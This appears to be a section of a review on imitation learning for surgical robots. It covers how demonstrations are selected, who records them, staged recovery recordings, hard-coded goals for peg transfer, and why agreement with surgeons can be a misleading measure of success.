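Several recent methods try to pick out good demonstrations automatically. *CuraEval* compared some of them under the same conditions. In this study, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, selected from robomimic's 300 mixed-skill demonstrations and compared each selection with a random one of the same size. The results for Square were:

| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | Most varied |
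|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 77.0% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations was significantly better than keeping a random half, but no method of selecting demonstrations was significantly better than using all of them. The results don't rule out a useful gain of a few percentage points from selection.

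The 75 shortest demonstrations (top row) surprisingly trained a policy no better than a random 75 did, even though 60 of them came from the better operators and only three from the worse ones. Perhaps the skilled, quick demonstrations covered too few situations. Selecting only to maximize variety did much worse than random, and 51 of the demonstrations chosen that way came from the worse operators.

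*CuraEval* also shows that a quality score can measure something simpler than its name suggests. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the total power in the frequency spectrum of the robot's hand position. Xu and colleagues proved that this score is

W = T Σ ‖x(t)‖²

where T is the number of recorded positions and x(t) is the position at time t. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave the score unchanged, so it can't detect jerky movement. On Square, its ranking had a correlation of 0.999 with a ranking by length. Using it to select surgical trials would mostly remove the slow ones, including those by surgeons who were slow because they were careful.

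Other scores do measure smoothness. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% higher success rate on a two-armed task after training on 50 smooth demonstrations selected from 300. But smoothness can't show whether a movement served the goal, since a trainee can carry a needle smoothly to the wrong dot. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) concludes that scores based only on actions miss the structural defects that harm policies. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) adds that detecting bad demonstrations is not the same as improving the policy, and that researchers rarely compare the two in controlled tests.

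A method called CUPID addresses this by using the goal. It runs a trained policy, records which attempts succeed, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the successes and failures. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), CUPID raised success on mixed-quality data by 38% on average, even though it kept some demonstrations that looked worse. In *CuraEval*, Xu and colleagues' own version of CUPID reached 82.0% success on Square, not significantly better than the 79.7% from using all the data.

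Small choices in testing can change the conclusion. Keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% under Xu and colleagues' original test procedure, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% under their revised procedure. Both comparisons used the same three random seeds for training.

### Who teaches surgical robots?

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders in a test outside the body, without human help. Its high-level policy produces instructions in words, and its low-level policy turns them into movements. The result is impressive, but it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

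The dataset paper *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research assistants with no clinical role recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. A press article, Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, instead says that the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. The assistants made more than 18,000 demonstrations, divided into 17 short tasks, on 34 pig gallbladders. The researchers left out about a tenth of the organs because of unusual anatomy.

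Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, trained a video simulator on 16,506 of these gallbladder recordings and 3,036 recordings of needle handling and knot tying on a suture pad. They attribute both sets to "expert operators", but for the gallbladder recordings, "expert" evidently means skilled at operating the robot, not experienced in surgery. The simulator predicts what the camera would show after each movement. On the suture-pad tasks, policies' success rates in the simulator correlated strongly with their success rates on the real robot.

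Moghani, Nelson and colleagues (2025) use the word "expert" even more loosely in *SUFIA-BC*. They trained policies on 50 "expert demonstrations" per simulated task, recorded with virtual-reality controllers, which they recommend partly because operators need little training. The best policy for passing a needle from one arm to the other succeeded 58% of the time.

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations on artificial models with videos of surgery on real tissue. Operators guided the robot through 1,000 needle pick-ups and 700 cuts, but the description of this work doesn't give their training or skill. The videos lacked kinematic data, so a program estimated the instruments' positions from the images. Adding the videos substantially improved the policies' performance on real tissue. But the estimated positions were off by an average of 6.3 mm for the needle instrument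 and 9.5 mm for the scissors, so the policies probably learned more from the videos about what tissue looks like than about exactly where the surgeon was aiming.

Yee and colleagues did train their robot on surgeons' demonstrations, using sensors attached to ordinary hand-held instruments to record operations on four live rabbits. They kept 849 of the 1,003 recordings, rejecting most of the others for poor sensor data rather than poor technique. The trained robot completed the appendectomy in three of four other live rabbits. In the fourth, the arm's safety limits stopped it before the learned policy could act. A surgeon also had to indicate the stage of the operation by keypress, because the program meant to recognize it was unreliable.

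Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, had one operator record all 160 demonstrations to avoid uneven style. The operator did an assistant's job, grasping the loose thread and pulling it aside after each stitch. Four kinds of policy succeeded in 50% to 75% of controlled tests, and the best completed 92% of stitches while working with a surgeon.

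None of these descriptions of data collection includes a skill score for the demonstrators. Researchers seem to deal with uneven skill mostly by recruiting a few practiced people and standardizing the task. Hansen and colleagues even projected the correct starting positions for the instruments into the operator's headset. These practices work well for building a robot, but they leave little variation for studying how mistakes affect the inferred goal.

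### Recording recoveries and failures on purpose

If skilled people demonstrate only perfect movements, the robot has no examples of how to recover from problems. Hansen and colleagues therefore recorded "recovery" versions of every grasping, clipping and cutting task. The operator started with an instrument in an unusual place, as if something had already gone wrong, and then completed the task.

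Unlike a novice's trial, each of these recordings starts after the supposed mistake, so a policy can copy the correction without copying what caused it. The researchers also stored recoveries in separately named folders, which identify the starting position as one to get away from. A novice's trial contains both the slanted entry and the withdrawal, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. To remove the entry, someone has to watch the video and decide what the novice was trying to do.

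A recovery label still gives only part of the goal. It shows that a position is unwanted, but not how bad it is or why. Staged recoveries also cover only the errors the researchers thought of, and a robot may make others.

The suture-pad recordings in Zbinden and colleagues' study include complete failures, and a preliminary comparison suggested that these helped the video simulator learn. A simulator has to predict what follows from a bad movement, and one trained only on successes might show the gripper holding a needle it had missed. The researchers also trained a program to label simulated attempts as successes or failures.

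Researchers sometimes correct recordings to reflect what the demonstrators intended. To save tissue, the operators in Hansen and colleagues' study usually placed the scissors around the duct or artery without closing them, and made a real cut only in the last repetition. A robot that copied the rehearsals exactly would learn to stop just before cutting, so the researchers altered the recorded jaw angles to make the scissors appear to close. In the rabbit recordings, the surgeon rehearsed cuts by pressing the pedal with the current switched off, so the pedal signal still shows when the surgeon would have applied the current.

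### Programming the goal instead

When researchers can write down the goal, the demonstrators' skill matters much less. In *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer*, Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues (2022) automated the peg-transfer exercise, which involves moving six blocks across a board and back. They defined success at each step: lifting the block off its peg, passing it to the other arm if required, and placing it on the target peg. The robot calculated fast paths between these points.

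People guided the robot to collect training data, but only through random movements unrelated to the exercise. A neural network trained on 18 minutes of this data learned how the robot's stretchy cables made its joints deviate from their commands.

The researchers then compared the robot with a surgical resident and nine volunteers in 3,384 trials. The robot was about as accurate as the resident and significantly faster and more consistent than all ten people, and it had the fewest collisions. It could also pick up the next block with one arm while placing the previous one with the other. People don't usually do this, so a policy that only copied them would probably not have learned to do it.

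Peg transfer is unusually easy to specify because a block is either on its peg or not. A program for suturing would also need to specify how much pull the tissue can stand and how to balance limiting that pull against working quickly.

### Does agreement with surgeons measure success?

If the goal is hard to write down, researchers can instead check whether a program does what the recorded surgeons did. Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025), in *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, used this test on CholecT50, a collection of 50 gallbladder operations. Annotators had labeled each action with an instrument, a verb and a target, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. The programs watched the video and predicted the surgeon's actions up to several seconds ahead. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction:

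| Program | Current action | 1 second ahead | 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 34.6% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| Imitation with inverse reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from video | 33.2% | 22.6% | 15.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 33.1% | 14.0% | 3.1% |

Boels and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have found valid alternatives that the test counted as wrong. They are right that the test favors imitation, but their experiment gives little reason to think the alternatives were good. The two lowest-scoring programs were rewarded for matching the surgeons, so nothing in their training encouraged a better way to operate. The inverse reinforcement learning program learned its reward by treating departures from the surgeons' actions as bad examples. All four programs were therefore trained to copy, and direct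 copying worked best. Nobody tested whether any of the predicted actions would have helped a patient.

Scoring a robot by its agreement with surgeons can also penalize an improvement. A robot that always kept its instrument in view would agree with the JIGSAWS surgeons on only 43 of their 163 left-hand pulls (26%), while one that always lost sight of it would agree on 74%.

Yee and colleagues found a similar conflict in simulated operations. They started with a vision network trained on general images and retrained between zero and four of its final layers on the surgical recordings. They counted a violation when an instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the body wall, and a full approach when the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue without a violation:

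| Layers retrained | Average difference from surgeons' actions | Violations | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The policy that matched the surgeons most closely was the most dangerous. Each row covers only 16 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the rise in violations from 6% to 69% almost certainly isn't. The comparison with surgeons checks one short stretch of movement at a time, always starting from where the surgeon was, so it doesn't measure what happens after the robot's own small errors have taken it somewhere else.

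Agreement is still a reasonable measure for a program that only has to anticipate a surgeon's actions, such as one that prepares the next instrument. Researchers need to test a robot that performs surgery by letting it act and then checking the result.

That requires a definition of success, which can leave out part of what the surgeon wanted. Yee and colleagues point out that a robot that does nothing never commits a violation, so they couldn't choose a policy by safety alone. In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, an attempt counted as a success if the robot grasped the thread, although a human assistant also has to keep the tension on it gentle.

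Yee and colleagues also observed their rabbits for a week after surgery, which comes closer to measuring how well surgery serves the patient. All four survived, including the one whose operation the surgeon had to complete by hand, so survival couldn't show whether the robot had operated as well as a surgeon would have.
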